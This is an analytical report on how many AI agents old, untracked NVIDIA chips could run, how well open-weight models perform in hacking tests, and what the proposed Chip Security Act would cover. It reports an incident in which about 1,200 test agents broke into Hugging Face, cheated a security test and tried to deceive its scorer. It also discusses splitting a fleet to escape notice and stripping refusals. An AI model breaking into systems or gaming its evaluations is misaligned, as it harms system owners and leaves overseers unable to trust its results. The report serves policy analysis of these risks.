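### How many A100s and H100s NVIDIA sold

Epoch AI estimates quarterly sales of AI chips. The table adds up these estimates for the A100, the A800 and the H100. Epoch's H100 figures include the H200.

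| Chip | Period | Units | Range | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | 896,000 | 688,000 to 1,164,000 | 282,000 |
| A800 | Late 2022–2023 | 121,000 | 93,000 to 158,000 | 38,000 |
| H100 and H200 | Late 2022–2024 | 3,600,000 | 3,058,000 to 4,235,000 | 3,600,000 |

Each range runs from the sum of the quarterly 5th percentiles to the sum of the quarterly 95th percentiles, which makes it somewhat too wide because errors in different quarters partly cancel. But some errors affect every quarter in the same direction. For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for these estimates divides NVIDIA's revenue by an assumed price of $10,000 to $15,000 per A100, and a wrong price would shift the whole total.

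The H100 count has a better check. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million for the same period.

The A100 total is incomplete because NVIDIA began shipping the chip in June 2020 and Epoch's data start in early 2022. Epoch argues that its data still cover most NVIDIA chips in existence, since chips probably last three to six years and sales have grown quickly. That argument is weaker for the A100 because the data exclude its first year and a half of sales.

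Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on peak 8-bit arithmetic, and an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100. A100s account for 1.6% of the 18.1 million H100-equivalents in Epoch's table, which runs to late 2025. Including A800s raises the share to 1.8%. Epoch estimates that the world's total grows 3.3-fold a year, so the A100's share has probably fallen below 1% by now.

That figure understates how useful A100s are for running models. An 80 GB A100 has as much memory as an H100 and about 60% of its bandwidth.

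### Agents per A100

Meituan's block-wise INT8 version of R1 generated 139 tokens a second per A100. If each agent writes 30 tokens a second, one A100 supports 4.6 agents and 10,000 A100s support about 46,000. All the A100s and A800s in Epoch's table would support 4.7 million agents. That total is an upper bound for this model and workload, since it assumes every chip still works and does nothing else.

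Real agents also read text and wait for tools. To include both, compare the length of one step with the chip time it uses:

agents per chip = seconds per step ÷ chip-seconds per step

A chip-second is one chip working for one second. The agent in the home-machine example reads 3,000 new tokens and writes 300 in each step. Writing takes 10 seconds at 30 tokens a second. At 139 tokens per chip-second, it uses 300 ÷ 139 = 2.2 chip-seconds, which again gives 4.6 agents per chip.

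Reading the prompt also takes chip time. Zhang and colleagues ran R1 on a server with eight H20s, where it read 16,500 tokens a second, or about 2,060 per chip. The A100 has about twice the H20's peak 8-bit speed, but its software is less well tuned, so 2,000 tokens a second per A100 is a reasonable assumption. At that speed, reading 3,000 tokens takes 1.5 chip-seconds, which lowers the number of agents to 2.7 per chip.

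A chip can support more agents when they spend part of each step waiting, because it can serve other agents in the meantime. If each step includes 10 seconds of waiting for a program to run or a web page to load, the step takes 20 seconds instead of 10 but uses no more chip time, so one A100 supports 5.5 agents.

Long contexts make a larger difference for R1. Over 30 such steps, the average context is about 50,000 tokens. At that length, attention alone takes about 850 billion operations per token written, more than eleven times what the active weights take. An A100 running at half its 16-bit peak needs 5.4 milliseconds for this, on top of the 7.2 milliseconds per token implied by Meituan's speed. Writing slows to about 79 tokens a second per chip.

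Reading can use a form of attention that takes less compute, with about 250 billion operations per token at that length, but it still slows from 2,000 tokens a second to about 480. Each step now uses about 10 chip-seconds, so one A100 supports two agents with the waits and one without them.

Memory is less of a limit in this example. With R1, the cache for a 50,000-token context takes 3.5 GB, so the 19 GB left on each chip with data-parallel attention can hold five. The server could also move a waiting agent's cache to ordinary memory in about a tenth of a second. If it instead discarded the cache and reread the whole history at every step, one A100 would support only about 0.3 agents.

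A newer model, V4-Flash, avoids most of this overhead. In a test with 16 users that included very long prompts, yobo2u's version generated 154 tokens a second per A800. If it also reads 2,000 tokens a second per chip, one A100 supports about six agents with 10-second waits, or twelve with 30-second waits. Larger batches would probably allow more.

Kimi K3 is at the other extreme. A user measured 147 tokens a second on sixteen H200s. If one copy on 32 A100s matched that, it would produce about as much text as five agents writing 30 tokens a second each. In practice it would probably run more agents at a much lower speed.

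| Model and workload | Agents per A100 | Agents on 10,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| R1, writing only | 4.6 | 46,000 |
| R1, reading and writing | 2.7 | 27,000 |
| R1, with 10-second waits | 5.5 | 55,000 |
| R1, with 10-second waits and long contexts | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| R1, with long contexts and no waits | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| R1, long contexts, rereading everything at each step | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| V4-Flash, with 10-second waits | 6 | 60,000 |
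| V4-Flash, with 30-second waits | 12 | 120,000 |
| K3, writing only | 0.15 | 1,500 |

A count of agents can mislead. The row with 30-second waits has twice as many agents as the row above, but each completes half as many steps per hour.

### Agents per H100

The SGLang developers' results imply about 2,800 output tokens a second per H100 for R1 and similar models. At 30 tokens a second per agent, that is enough for 93 agents per chip, twenty times as many as on an A100. But 93 contexts of 50,000 tokens would take up about 330 GB, four times the chip's memory.

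The step calculation gives a more realistic estimate. At half of the H100's 16-bit peak, attention over 50,000 tokens adds 1.7 milliseconds to each token written, which cuts the speed from 2,800 tokens a second to about 480. If the H100 reads prompts at the same fraction of its peak as the A100, each step uses about 2.6 chip-seconds. One H100 then supports about eight agents with 10-second waits, or four without waits. That is four times as many as an A100 supports, roughly in line with the H100's faster arithmetic. Eight 50,000-token contexts need 28 GB of memory, which should fit if the operator spreads the model over enough chips.

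Zhang and colleagues provide a rough check from a real service. At their fastest service level, each H20 generating answers handled 12 requests at once and produced 423 tokens a second, or 35 per request. An equal number of chips read prompts, so the whole system handled about six requests per chip. Prompts were 4,096 tokens long and answers 1,536. An agent reads far more than that for each token it writes, but an H100 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as an H20.

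### How many of the chips are untracked

By November 2026, the A100s sold in 2022 and 2023 were about three to five years old. If 5% failed each year, 81% would still work after four years. Owners also retire working chips to make room for newer ones. They scrap some retired chips and sell others second-hand, which can move chips from a known operator to an unknown one. Demand for old chips is strong enough that Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership assumes CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud company, will retire none in 2026.

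That methodology attributes about 60% of the computing power of NVIDIA chips to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and roughly a quarter to owners Epoch AI cannot list individually. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes these owners as smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research organizations. Most of them probably aren't hiding their chips, so a quarter is closer to the share a public database would miss than to the share being concealed. The estimate also reflects mostly newer chips, and ownership of A100s may be different. Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of A100s before export controls began in 2022, and NVIDIA made the A800 for them.

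Public lists of individual clusters miss far more chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 41,208 A100s in identified clusters, less than 5% of those in Epoch's table. It counts 460,904 H100s and close relatives, about 11% of Epoch's total. It notes that national supercomputers are easy to count, while private fleets are larger and harder to observe.

Smuggling is the clearest evidence that large numbers of chips can end up with unknown owners. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of US export controls. By its median estimate, Chinese customers have legally bought 400,000 NVIDIA chips since 2022. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia.

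A surviving chip also has to be in a usable server. V4-Flash fits on one server with eight linked A100s, even if they have only 40 GB each, while Meituan's R1 needs sixteen A100s with 80 GB each. Epoch does not separate the 40 GB and 80 GB versions. Single cards in workstations are much less useful for models of this size. Servers running different copies of a model do not need to be in one place, because each copy can run independently.

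The next table multiplies these factors. The shares are rough assumptions, chosen to show how much the result depends on them.

| | A100 and A800: low | Middle | High | H100 and H200: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped | 781,000 | 1,017,000 | 1,321,000 | 3,058,000 | 3,600,000 | 4,235,000 |
| Still working | 40% | 70% | 85% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Outside known operators | 10% | 25% | 40% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
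| In usable servers | 30% | 60% | 80% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Usable untracked chips | 9,400 | 107,000 | 359,000 | 122,000 | 567,000 | 1,287,000 |
| Agents per chip | 1 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Agents | 9,400 | 640,000 | 4.3 million | 490,000 | 4.5 million | 31 million |

For A100s, the low case uses R1 with long contexts and no waits, and the middle and high cases use V4-Flash. For H100s, the low and middle cases use R1. The high case uses V4-Flash and assumes that it, too, supports four times as many agents on an H100 as on an A100, which nobody seems to have tested.

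The high result for A100s is about 460 times the low one. The largest part of that gap, a factor of twelve, comes from the model and workload, which the operator can choose. The share of chips outside known operators contributes a factor of four. The assumptions are unlikely to be all low or all high at once, so a realistic range would be narrower than the one between the low and high columns.

In the middle case, the H100s would support seven times as many agents as the A100s, so the total depends much more on the newer legacy chips than on the older ones. The table stops at the end of 2024. By October 2025, NVIDIA had also sold about 2.5 million B200s and B300s, according to Epoch AI.

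These totals cover many separate owners, and no single group would control more than a small share. A more useful figure for one owner is that 10,000 A100s could run about 10,000 to 120,000 agents with R1 or V4-Flash, depending on the workload.

### Comparison with real deployments

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unsanctioned activity between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they found a general way to cheat on the security test they were taking, and they then spent days trying to deceive the program that scored it.

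Running all 1,200 agents at the same time would take about 260 A100s, or 33 servers, at 4.6 agents per chip, and 1,200 A100s at one agent per chip. Fewer chips would have been enough if the agents worked in turns over the week.

The agents ran on OpenAI's own models, which may need more hardware per agent than R1 does. The comparison shows that a modest fleet of older chips could run that many agents, but not that R1 or V4-Flash could have carried out the attack.

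A company that wanted 30,000 agents for its own staff would need about 6,500 A100s on the same assumptions, or 5,000 with V4-Flash and 10-second waits. Either would be a large purchase, but both numbers are well below the middle estimate of 107,000 usable untracked A100s.

The largest AI companies have far more computing power than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 107,000 A100s in the middle case amount to 34,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of OpenAI's total. The 567,000 H100s would equal a third of OpenAI's total, but they are divided among many owners. OpenAI has also grown since then.

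### A published estimate of agent numbers

Published estimates of agent populations are rare, and the most detailed one concerns a leading AI company rather than an untracked fleet. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, estimates how many agents such a company could use to automate its own research. The company would run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of that year, using only 6% of its computing power. The forecast's summary gives a higher number for late 2027, about a million copies.

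Dean's agents are much faster than the ones above. His conversion puts 230 tokens a second at about 20 times human thinking speed, so 30 tokens a second is a little under three times. If the early-2027 fleet ran its agents at 30 tokens a second with the same total output, it could run 2.3 million of them.

Dean also assumes a very different model, equivalent to a dense one with 10 trillion parameters in early 2027, while R1 uses 37 billion for each token. In his example, a specialized chip with 17.8 TB of memory holds the 5 TB of weights and has 11 TB for the cache. That is enough for 440 copies with an average context of 20,000 tokens, or 1.25 MB of cache per token, compared with 70 KB for R1 and about 7 KB for V4-Flash.

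His calculation therefore assigns each context far more memory than current open-weight models need. On the other hand, he assumes custom chips that he expected companies to have in 2027, each with the memory bandwidth of about 200 H100s. He also calculates speed from bandwidth alone, which leaves out the time spent reading prompts and the arithmetic limit that slows R1 on an A100.

At Meituan's speed, the 107,000 A100s in the middle case would produce about 15 million tokens a second, a fifth of what Dean's company would produce in early 2027. But his agents are superhuman programmers, so token counts are a poor measure of how much work each fleet could do.

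### Electricity and the chance of staying unnoticed

Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, because of cooling, networking and other server components. A site with 10,000 A100s drawing 400 watts each would therefore use about 8 megawatts, and its electricity would cost about $14 million a year at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 260 A100s that could run 1,200 agents would use about 0.2 megawatts.

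H100s need more power per chip than A100s but less per R1 agent. Epoch AI calculates from CoreWeave's disclosures that the computing equipment alone needs 1,472 watts per H100, or about 15 megawatts for 10,000 of them. An R1 agent with long contexts and 10-second waits needs about 180 watts on H100s before cooling, compared with 400 on A100s including cooling.

Eight megawatts is small for the AI industry. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported Epoch's estimate that the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts, over a thousand times as much. CoreWeave had only 10 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2022, with 17,000 GPUs.

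The electricity company, the landlord and whoever installed the cooling would all know about such a site. But they would see an ordinary small data centre, and the power bill would not show which model the chips were running or for what purpose. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether a fleet of this size could escape attention, so any answer rests on this kind of reasoning.

An operator could make the fleet less conspicuous by splitting it across, for example, twenty sites with 500 A100s each. Each site would draw about 0.4 megawatts. Splitting the fleet would reduce performance only slightly. At about four bytes per token, 46,000 agents writing 30 tokens a second produce about 44 megabits of text a second, which an ordinary fibre connection can carry.

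Public tracking would probably not find the fleet. Epoch AI does not record where chips are, and its separate list of large data centres covers less than half of the world's AI computing power. Even large gaps in an operator's records may take time to discover. Epoch AI cites reports of smuggling, including an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from NVIDIA.

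A much larger fleet would be harder to hide. Running a million agents with V4-Flash, at six per chip, would take about 167,000 A100s and 130 megawatts of power. That is more than a third of the power capacity CoreWeave had at the end of 2024, when it was one of the largest AI cloud companies.

The agents' behaviour may attract attention before the building does. Agents that only write code or analyse documents can work without contacting anyone, but those that send messages, open accounts or attack computers leave traces on other people's systems. Running more of these agents leaves more traces for investigators to connect.

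## Which risks depend on new chips

Critics of chip tracking can draw an argument from the cases so far. It has three premises:

1. People can already download AI models that are able to do serious harm.
2. Chips already in circulation can run and modify those models.
3. Rules for tracking new chips reach neither the downloaded models nor the old chips.

If all three are true, tracking new chips can't prevent that harm. The conclusion doesn't apply to models that nobody has trained yet, or to uses that need more computing power than old chips can supply. The main replies to the argument concern these two cases.

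### How open models do in hacking tests

The best independent evidence of harmful ability comes from cybersecurity. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models with older closed ones. The institute gave each model 70 tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier on both easy and expert-level tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

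The institute also tested longer attacks on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out. The institute's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag therefore fits the best open model better than it fits V4-Pro.

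Open models lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The lag could widen again, because the open models in this test matched closed models from before April 2026, when two new closed models made some of the largest gains in hacking that the institute had seen.

Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on the same network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in which K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

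The two institutes conclude that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone gives it initial access. Real networks can be harder targets than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no consequences for setting off alarms, and a path to the goal that its designers had built in.

ExploitBench tests a narrower skill, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which attackers can run any code they like on the target. The strongest US models, with their outside filters switched off, did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

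By November, Moonshot claimed a much higher score of 74.7% on ExploitBench for K3.1 Pro, in a company table published by IT之家. That is close to the US average in July, but the leading closed models had since reached 83% to 100%. On ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test in the table, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. Moonshot may have used different settings from the two institutes, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 32% is real.

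A smaller model can also be better at hacking. On Moonshot's internal exploit test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, while the larger K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. V4.1-Flash's main weights fit on one server with eight A100s, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need the largest open model or the memory to hold it.

In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular describes tests on a copy of K3 that it ran itself. The model was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. It adapted public techniques, built its own tools and checked each stage before moving on.

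### Biology and real attacks

The evidence on biology is less direct. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. It also estimates, based on outside data, that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. Together, these findings suggest that open models have reached a similar level or soon will, but neither directly measures what an open model can do in biology.

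In Moonshot's table, open and closed models perform about equally well on BioMysteryBench, a biology test. Three open models scored between 79.6% and 80.6%, and three closed ones between 78.9% and 81.9%. But a model can be good at biology without knowing how to make a weapon, and making one also takes materials, equipment and practical experience. The most direct test remains OpenAI's 2025 attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous, in which the model stayed below the company's threshold for giving a novice meaningful help.

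Open models may refuse fewer dangerous questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it used for comparison.

Public reports of real attacks with open models are much rarer than test results. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described one in July 2025. Malware called LAMEHUG used Hugging Face's online service to send requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model wrote commands to collect information and documents from infected computers. The attackers didn't need AI chips of their own. In the break-in at Hugging Face a year later, the agents used OpenAI's closed models.

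Neither case involved attackers running an open model on their own old chips. Such an attack would be hard to recognize, because no company would have a record of the prompts. The lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

Good evidence supports the claim that downloadable models can already do serious harm through attacks on weakly defended networks. The same claim about biological weapons is plausible but unproven.

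### How much computing power each kind of misuse needs

The Last Ones offers a way to estimate what one attack would take on old chips. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 at the prices the UK institute cites, or 85 cents per million. This low price suggests that most of the tokens were earlier text that the server reused from its cache. If the average context was 50,000 tokens, an attempt that used all 100 million would have about 2,000 steps.

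Suppose K3 writes 300 tokens in each step and then waits 10 seconds for a tool. At the 5.8 tokens a second that Hyperstack got from 32 PCIe H100s, each step would take a little over a minute and the whole attempt about 34 hours. Renting the chips for that long would cost about $2,200. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and running all ten at this speed would take about 14 days and cost about $22,000.

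A criminal group could afford that, although a hosted model would be much cheaper. The institute estimates $46 per attempt for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. With V4-Flash, one server with eight A100s could run about 48 agents at once and finish each attempt in around 11 hours, which allows about a hundred attempts a day. But V4-Flash would probably not get as far into the network as K3 did.

The table extends the comparison to larger projects. The agent numbers come from the fleet estimates, and the training times are for A100s running at an assumed 30% of their 16-bit peak.

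| Project | Example | A100s needed | What new chips would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | V4-Flash without refusals | 8 | Little |
| Criminal group | Repeated attacks with K3 | 24 to 32 | Speed and cost |
| Large group | 1,200 agents using R1 | 260 to 1,200 | Speed and cost |
| State-sized fleet | One million agents using V4-Flash | 167,000 | Size, power use and visibility |
| Training a model like Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 for 37 days | Speed |
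| Training a much larger model | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 for 3.4 years | Whether it is practical |

Existing chips are clearly enough for a single attacker or a criminal group. They also have enough memory for the kinds of fine-tuning those attackers would want, and removing a model's refusals takes very little computation.

A state could also run its fleet on old chips if it could find 167,000 of them and supply about 130 megawatts. But it would have good reason to prefer newer chips, because a B200 using FP4 does nearly twelve times as much arithmetic per watt as an A100 using 16-bit precision. That efficiency matters when a chip serves many agents at once.

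Ten thousand A100s could train another Kimi K2 in 37 days if they were in one well-connected cluster and the developer already knew what to do. That estimate excludes failed experiments and reinforcement learning. But K2 was more than a year old by late 2026, and a developer who needed 3.4 years for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would fall far behind. Recent chips that shipped before any tracking requirement would be more useful. Ten thousand H100s could finish that run in about 13 months, and 100,000 could finish it in under six weeks.

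### What the Chip Security Act would require

The most important tracking proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill that was close to passing the US Congress in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with two other export-control measures. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Trump administration commented on the measures in November but did not endorse them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

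The bill became less strict as it moved through Congress. The original text, published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version required neither location tracking nor a remote off switch.

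Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out a detailed version from June. Eastland's sources say the bills changed little during the final negotiations, so it is a reasonable guide to the law, though not its final text. Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips that companies send abroad. The mechanism has to help show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China. It can take several forms:

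- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's data centre
- regular statements from a trusted company, usually an American one, that all the chips are accounted for
- a location check that uses the time a chip takes to answer a message
- another method that Commerce considers reliable

For the location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so that another machine cannot answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, which sets a limit:

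distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but often not which building it is in.

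The June text does not direct Commerce to require an off switch, physical changes to the chip or a mechanism that seriously weakens its security. It exempts chips inside the United States, and Commerce could waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act mainly want to stop chip smuggling to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that they cite criminal charges over billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips and a House committee's conclusion that DeepSeek developed its model with restricted NVIDIA chips. A location check could reveal that a server bound for Malaysia had ended up in China, even if its paperwork was in order.

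The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the chips' location function, including in allied countries that rely on American hardware. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The June text addresses part of this criticism by allowing inspections instead of new software, but inspections take more staff time and can miss chips moved between visits.

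Neither side is mainly arguing about private misuse of open models. The bill was not designed to prevent such misuse, so it would be unfair to call it a failure on those grounds. But anyone who proposes chip tracking as a defence against this misuse has to explain how it would work against someone who already has the chips and the weights.

### What happens to chips that have already shipped

The duty in the June text applies when a company exports a chip, sends it on to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. A company in Malaysia that bought H100s in 2024 and keeps using them would have no new obligation, but selling them after the rule took effect could trigger one. The bill would cover part of the legal second-hand trade abroad, but not sales within the United States.

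The bill covers old chips only if they are powerful enough. It uses the definition in existing export controls, whose main limit since October 2023 has been a score of 4,800. The score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An A100 scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the limit. A V100 scores about 125 × 16 = 2,000, so its owner could sell it abroad without adding a tracking mechanism.

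Read literally, one clause could cover chips exported years ago, because it lets Commerce verify and record the owner and location of a chip that "has been exported." But the clause doesn't require Commerce to do this, and officials would first have to find owners who may not want to be found.

NVIDIA's own tracking program, Fleet Intelligence, works on some chips already in use. It runs on the customer's server and sends data to NVIDIA. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that NVIDIA said on 30 November that it would require the program at neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which would include the H100 but not the A100.

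Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but NVIDIA has not announced penalties for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA had sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024, so even if every covered GPU were one of these models, Fleet Intelligence would cover less than 3% of those sold. NVIDIA can pressure a neocloud that wants to buy more chips, but not someone who buys a used server at an auction.

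A law can also regulate how people use chips of any age. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such a rule can apply to chips that a cloud company bought years ago. According to Eastland, it is a first step towards blocking access to clusters large enough to train advanced models, so it is aimed at training rather than small-scale use.

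Informants might locate chips that tracking programs can't. A separate bill, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). A former employee who knew where a company had sent its chips in 2024 would then have a strong reason to report it.

The June text contains no buy-back and no general duty for current owners to register their chips. A 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, would go much further by requiring governments to move existing clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power into monitored facilities. Six servers with a total of 48 A100s fall just below that limit but have enough memory to run Kimi K3.

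A buy-back would have a similar gap. Buying all the A100s and A800s in Epoch AI's estimates at $10,000 each would cost about $10 billion, which a large government could afford. Owners with little use for their chips would be the most likely to accept. Anyone who kept a private cluster for misuse could refuse, and a government could compel them only if it knew who they were.

The claim that tracking misses old chips is mostly true of small private owners, but less true of cloud companies, which regulators can identify and which depend on NVIDIA for new chips and support.

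### Why the next open model still needs new chips

Every open model first has to be trained on a large scale, and the developer usually needs recent chips to compete. Moonshot AI attributes K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 to much more reinforcement learning, and says that more computing power brought stable, predictable gains. With fewer chips, Moonshot would presumably have taken longer or released a weaker model.

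Advocates of chip controls see delaying future models as their main opportunity. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) says that Chinese technology founders describe access to computing power, rather than money or engineers, as their main constraint. It also quotes an estimate that rival AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If controls slowed Chinese developers, the next open model would arrive later, though nobody could recall the current ones.

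A delay would help defenders. The UK institute describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, because some defenders can use the closed models first. That lag is now 4 to 7 months, so delaying open releases by another 5 or 6 months would roughly double it.

Critics can reply that controls have not stopped strong open models so far. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which NVIDIA had designed to comply with the export rules of the time. Smuggling may have brought several hundred thousand more chips to China. US policy has also been inconsistent. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then and NVIDIA later halted its H200 sales there.

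These facts show that the controls leak, but the controls may still have an effect. Nobody can observe how good K3 would have been, or how early it would have come out, if Moonshot could have bought any chip it wanted. The length of the delay is one of the main open questions in this debate.

Chip controls on China also leave developers elsewhere free to release open-weight models. OpenAI and Meta, which are American, and Mistral, which is French, have all done so, and they can buy new chips legally. A location check would confirm that their chips were in a permitted country, but the companies could still use them to train the next open model. Preventing that would require rules about training or release. A record of large clusters might help with such rules but would not be enough by itself.

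### How quickly old chips lose importance

Chips without tracking will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power once a tracking rule takes effect. Epoch AI estimates that total computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips shipped before the rule would account for about 30% of the total after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three. Chip failures would lower these shares further.

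Each year of delay adds more untracked chips than all earlier years combined. Epoch AI estimated that there were about 18 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. At the same growth rate, there would be about 60 million at the end of 2026 and almost 200 million a year later. If the Chip Security Act became law in December 2026 and Commerce took the full year allowed to implement it, roughly 140 million H100-equivalents could ship during that year. By comparison, all the A100s and A800s in Epoch AI's estimates total 0.3 million H100-equivalents.

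Most of those new chips will go to large companies whose identities are known, and some will probably receive tracking software later. The estimate also assumes that growth continues at its recent rate. Still, the rule's starting date matters much more than old A100s for limiting the number of untracked chips.

Whether a small share of computing power matters depends on the risk. The computing power needed to break into a poorly defended hospital's network doesn't increase when other people buy new chips, and better models may reduce it. Some other risks depend on how much computing power each side has. If defenders use AI agents to search their software for flaws, an attacker with 1% of their computing power will usually find new flaws later than they do. A state with so small a share will usually also fall behind its rivals in research or weapons design. Chip controls are therefore more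 useful against large rivals than against small groups that need only one success.

### Release decisions, hosting and defence

A developer's decision to publish the weights affects owners of old and new chips alike. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot says it does not want its open releases to surpass the best existing models at hacking, so it removed some cyber-related training material from K3.1 Pro. But this achieves little if attackers can use another company's model that is just as capable, and V4.1-Flash scored higher on Moonshot's own exploit test.

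Governments could set a common limit. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The rule might affect some Chinese open models if officials treated publishing weights as an export. It would also be hard to apply, because the skills used to find a flaw help in repairing it.

Testing before release gives a government or developer a chance to react if there is enough time. Moonshot released K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before that date. Even if the results had been alarming, neither institute could have ordered Moonshot, a Chinese company, to withhold the weights.

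Companies that host open models can filter requests, keep records and close accounts, as developers of closed models do. Using a hosted service is much cheaper than running the model oneself, and attackers who choose it give the host a chance to notice them. Hugging Face, for example, could in principle have blocked the LAMEHUG requests. Careful attackers can avoid this monitoring by choosing a careless host or running the model themselves, so it works best against people who lack money, skill or patience.

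Better defences reduce the harm from any model on any chip. The UK institute's results are for networks without active defenders, and it points to official British advice to improve basic security and use AI in defence. Moonshot argues that open models can help organizations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. This helps only organizations that then fix what they find. Many organizations with the weakest security have few staff to do this, and current open models are best able to attack them.

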